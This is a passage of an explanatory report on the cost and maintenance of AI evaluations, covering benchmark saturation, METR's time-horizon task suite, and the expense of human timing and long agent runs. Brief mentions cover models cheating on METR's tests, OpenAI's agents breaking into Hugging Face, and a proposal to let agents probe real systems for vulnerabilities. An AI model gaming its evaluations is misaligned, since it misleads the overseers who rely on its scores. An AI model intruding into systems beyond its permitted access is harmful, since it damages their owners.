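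The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but require more people. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of success from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 350 people per group at a threshold of 0.05 and 600 at 0.005. Active Site's 153 participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. On the same schedule, 700 people would spend more than 100,000 hours and 1,200 people nearly 180,000. According to the guidelines, finding out whether AI helps skilled users more than beginners takes about four times as many people as measuring the average effect.

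The guidelines' drafters acknowledge that some teams will find the full set too demanding. They don't offer a lighter version because they think the guidelines depend on one another, but they suggest templates and training to reduce the work. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

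## Keeping evaluations current

Automated tests don't need new participants each time, but they become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Waiting until then to start on a replacement is too late, because more models will come out before it is ready.

### How long a test lasts

BBQ, a test of social bias, took about two person-years to build, spread over six months. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a single evaluation could take tens of people several months. It advised governments to fund one good test instead of ten weaker ones, and to pay for constant monitoring to detect when a test stops being useful.

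FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest group of problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, stopped being useful after 14 months. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, or two or three of the 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected the problems in between and cut their number to 43, so the two scores aren't from exactly the same test. But more than half of all FrontierMath problems needed no correction, so most of the rise probably came from better models.

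If a test takes six months to build, as BBQ did, and lasts 14 months, as Tier 4 did, its makers have only eight months before they must start on the next one. Some tests have given them even less time:

| Test | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 to early 2026 | OpenAI stopped reporting scores because of faulty tasks and leaked solutions |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | Models solved nearly everything |
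| SWE-bench Pro | Eight months | The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| METR's enlarged task suite | January to May 2026 | METR declared estimates above 16 hours unreliable |

People who only summarise the results also have trouble keeping up. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, first came out in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the report needed an update that October. By then the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to 25%, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam from about 5% to 25%.

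Tests that a program can mark will probably saturate first. According to an MIT Technology Review article relayed by Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It rewards a model for success, so it works best where a computer can check the answer. Automatic tests are also cheapest to build and run in those subjects, so evaluators have the most tests for the skills that developers can improve fastest.

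### Why METR ran out of long tasks

Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, which helped at first. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, just over three months after the update, METR added its warning about estimates above 16 hours.

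Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the estimate for a very strong model depends almost entirely on a few results.

An invented example shows how unstable this makes the result. Suppose a test has five tasks of 20 hours each, and a model has an even chance of being able to do any such task, so its true time horizon is 20 hours. Suppose also that it always passes the tasks it can do and always fails the others. The last column uses the simple curve from the first section with b at 0.6, roughly the value for Opus 4.5:

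| Tasks passed | Chance of this result | Time horizon it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | No estimate |
| 1 | 16% | 2 hours |
| 2 | 31% | 10 hours |
| 3 | 31% | 39 hours |
| 4 | 16% | 200 hours |
| 5 | 3% | No upper limit |

Passing one more task multiplies the estimate by four or five. Repeating each task six times wouldn't help, because this model gets the same result every time. METR's real estimates are steadier because they also use the shorter tasks, but they are still very uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee pointed out that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact.

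With so few informative tasks, the evaluator's choices also matter more. METR (2026) gave the example of its March correction, which changed the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones. How METR treated cheating had a far larger effect when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026).

### Timing people on long tasks

METR's January update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR has measured how long people take for only five of them, down from six before the update, and relies on estimates for the rest.

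Measuring more of them would be expensive. The Decoder reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour when it worked out what human effort costs in the NanoGPT speedrun. At that rate, having three people attempt each of 20 tasks would cost:

| Length of each task | One attempt | All 60 attempts | Full-time work per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | $9,000 | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $72,000 | 1 day |
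| 40 hours | $6,000 | $360,000 | 1 week |
| 160 hours | $24,000 | $1.44 million | 4 weeks |

The real cost would be higher, because some people fail the tasks. METR uses only successful attempts and takes their geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If two people finish a task in four and nine hours and a third gives up after 12, METR counts it as a six-hour task. More people are likely to give up on longer tasks, so leaving out their time could make those tasks look shorter than they are. Recruitment also gets harder as tasks get longer, since an engineer with a job can do an eight-hour task at the weekend but can't take four weeks off for a four-week one.

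Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that METR had based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR's own description partly supports him, because most of the people it hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This problem affects the time horizons themselves more than comparisons between models. If ordinary professionals needed twice as long for every task, every model's time horizon would double, and newer models would still be ahead by the same factor. But METR has timed people on most of the short tasks and only estimated the times for most of the long ones, so the errors are unlikely to be the same for all tasks, and the trend could be wrong as well.

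Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Above that, difficulty rose steadily again. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who adds week-long tasks can't assume that they fit on the same scale, so Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots next to the time horizons, especially when adding longer tasks to a test.

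### Computing, time and secret material

Long tasks also need long agent runs. Published costs vary enormously:

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| UK AISI's hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens | About $10 per run |
| METR's NanoGPT speedrun | Up to $10,000 per run |
| ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-6 Astra, at one reasoning setting in one harness | About $30,000 on average |

With METR's usual six attempts, a task like the speedrun could cost up to $60,000 per model, and 20 such tasks up to $1.2 million. An evaluator without free computing credits like METR's would have to pay the full amount.

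Developers can afford these costs much more easily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Use at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day, a rate at which one researcher would use $60,000 worth in less than three days.

Spending more money doesn't always make a test faster. An evaluator can run a thousand short attempts at once, but can't split one long attempt among many computers, because each step depends on the one before. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person 160 hours takes the agent 32. If the software breaks near the end of the run, the evaluator loses more than a day, and an outside evaluator with one week of access has time for very few such failures.

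Developers face the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2026, The Information's article *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* reported a warning from OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. He expected that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely, so evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it. A company would then have to delay a finished model until testing ended, or release it based on shorter tests.

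Some tests also need expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a "hard mode" of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments push up prices.

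Twenty of these tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. They could also suddenly lose their value, because once somebody publishes a vulnerability, a model can look it up or learn it in training. An evaluator who keeps a flaw secret to protect the test leaves the software's users exposed.

One AI company dismissed Canal's concern and suggested that its model could find new vulnerabilities by itself on the open internet. That would be much cheaper, but the agent would be probing real systems. Axios published the remark soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

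### Routine maintenance

Even a test that isn't saturated needs regular work. In the January update to its task suite, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks, added 73 and revised 53. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long they take a human, and 13 got both. Only 102 tasks stayed as they were, fewer than half of the new suite.

Tasks also leak into training data. Anthropic noted in 2023 that MMLU's questions were more likely to appear there because the test was so widely used, so popularity shortens a test's useful life. An evaluator who replaces a leaked task needs one of similar difficulty, because a harder one will make the next model look worse than it is. The evaluator can check the difficulty by running a few older models on both tasks.

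For the same reason, a new version of a test needs results from old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had time horizons on the original suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness. METR also skipped models that were far behind the best at release, because they were unlikely to affect the trend. Developers decide when to withdraw old models, so an evaluator who delays the comparison may no longer be able to make it.

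The reruns changed the apparent speed of progress. These are METR's estimates for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025:

| Task suite | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 26 times |
| Enlarged | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 times |

Comparing GPT-4's original estimate with GPT-5's new one would give a 40-fold increase, which is wrong on either suite. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131.

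METR had switched to Inspect at the same time, so it ran some models in both the old and the new software to find out how much the switch mattered. Two of five models did significantly better in the old software on the original tasks, but three models scored almost the same in both on the new tasks. METR concluded that the software had a small effect and that most of the change came from the new tasks and chance. It believes the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It accepted a slight change in what the suite measures because it still considers the enlarged suite better.

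For models from before 2023, METR kept the original estimates and joined them to the new ones. The combined line has the same doubling time as the original, about seven months, but it mixes results from two different tests. METR labels the two sets separately on its charts, so readers can see where they join.

Scores from most benchmarks can't be joined into a long-term trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that when a harder test replaces a saturated one, the scores on the two aren't comparable. METR's solution was to put tasks from several benchmarks on one scale, human working time. The tasks ranged from one-second programming steps to problems on which an expert could make progress in eight hours.

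A team without a common scale can relate an old test to its replacement by running the same models on both before retiring the old one. This works only while some models get middling scores on both. If the best models score 97% on the old test and the others score close to zero on the new one, the team learns almost nothing about how the two relate. A developer can still use the retired test as a regression test.

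### Ways to replace a worn-out test

Keeping tasks private slows contamination but doesn't prevent saturation. It also makes a test harder for the evaluator to run and for outsiders to check, as with METR's tasks. Cisco told Axios that it built its own benchmark, which it kept internal, because existing tests couldn't measure its new security models. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, spoke of "a crisis in benchmarking" and suspected that companies might be training on benchmarks where everyone scores 95%. A private benchmark protects Cisco from that, but customers can't use it to compare Cisco's models with a rival's unless Cisco runs the test and publishes the results.

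The obvious replacement is a harder version of the same test, which usually keeps the scoring simple. METR did this in its November 2026 update by adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and warrant some caution, but if the trend continued, the length would grow about tenfold in a year, and METR would need ten-week tasks by late 2027. At $150 an hour, paying one person to attempt one of these tasks would cost $60,000.

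METR could instead make the test harder by demanding more reliability, since strong models still fail some fairly short tasks. But METR says that measuring a 99% time horizon would take many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and human times harder to measure reliably. A few broken tasks would also make 99% unreachable. If one task in 50 were impossible, even a perfect model couldn't score above 98%.

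Some long tasks are easy to mark. Epoch and METR built MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. The original program shows what a correct copy should do, so nobody has to write a model answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents can already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. It adds that agents do best where progress is easy to verify, as it is here, and much worse on challenges that need strategic judgement or stealth. A high score on MirrorCode is therefore weak evidence of those other abilities.

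Open-ended challenges can measure more abilities, and many have no maximum score. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR set agents eight challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. The November update includes tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people on these. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations.

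The difficulty is marking the results, because people have to read each one, may disagree, and can't mark a thousand runs in a week. The comparison with humans can also be weak. For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR based its estimate of human effort on interviews with two of the most active contributors and on an AI model's estimate of the work behind each improvement. The two methods agreed, but the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and that time is easy to misremember. The task also changes as people make progress. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR's agents started from a recent record. A later model that starts from a better record will find it harder to make further gains.

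Developers can also measure agents on their own staff's work, which keeps producing new tasks. OpenAI estimates how long each of its research tasks would take a person and how often agents complete it alone. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The mix of tasks can change from month to month, so the average could rise because staff gave agents more monitoring work, even if the model hadn't improved. Outsiders can't check for this because only OpenAI has the records.

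In 2023 Anthropic's models wrote multiple-choice questions in minutes that would have taken people days or months, and the company used them to screen its models for many kinds of troubling behaviour. People still had to check the questions, and Anthropic warned that a model could pass its own biases and made-up facts into the test, where they would be hard to separate from the results. Three years later METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. The two results don't conflict, because a list of multiple-choice questions is much simpler than a new evaluation. AI can produce more questions of a familiar kind, but so far evaluators can't rely on it to decide what the next test should measure.

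Organisations can spread the cost of evaluations by sharing the work. METR offered a bounty for task ideas, specifications and tested tasks in December 2023, and in 2026 it released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, which at least one government unit uses. Sharing tasks is riskier than sharing software, because every organisation that holds a copy of a task could leak it, and a fault in a shared task affects everybody's results at once. Two evaluators who use the same 20 long tasks will also tend to agree with each other even if those tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI. If each instead built ten different tasks and they exchanged only the results, each would pay for half as many tasks and still have results from 20, but would have to trust the other's scoring.
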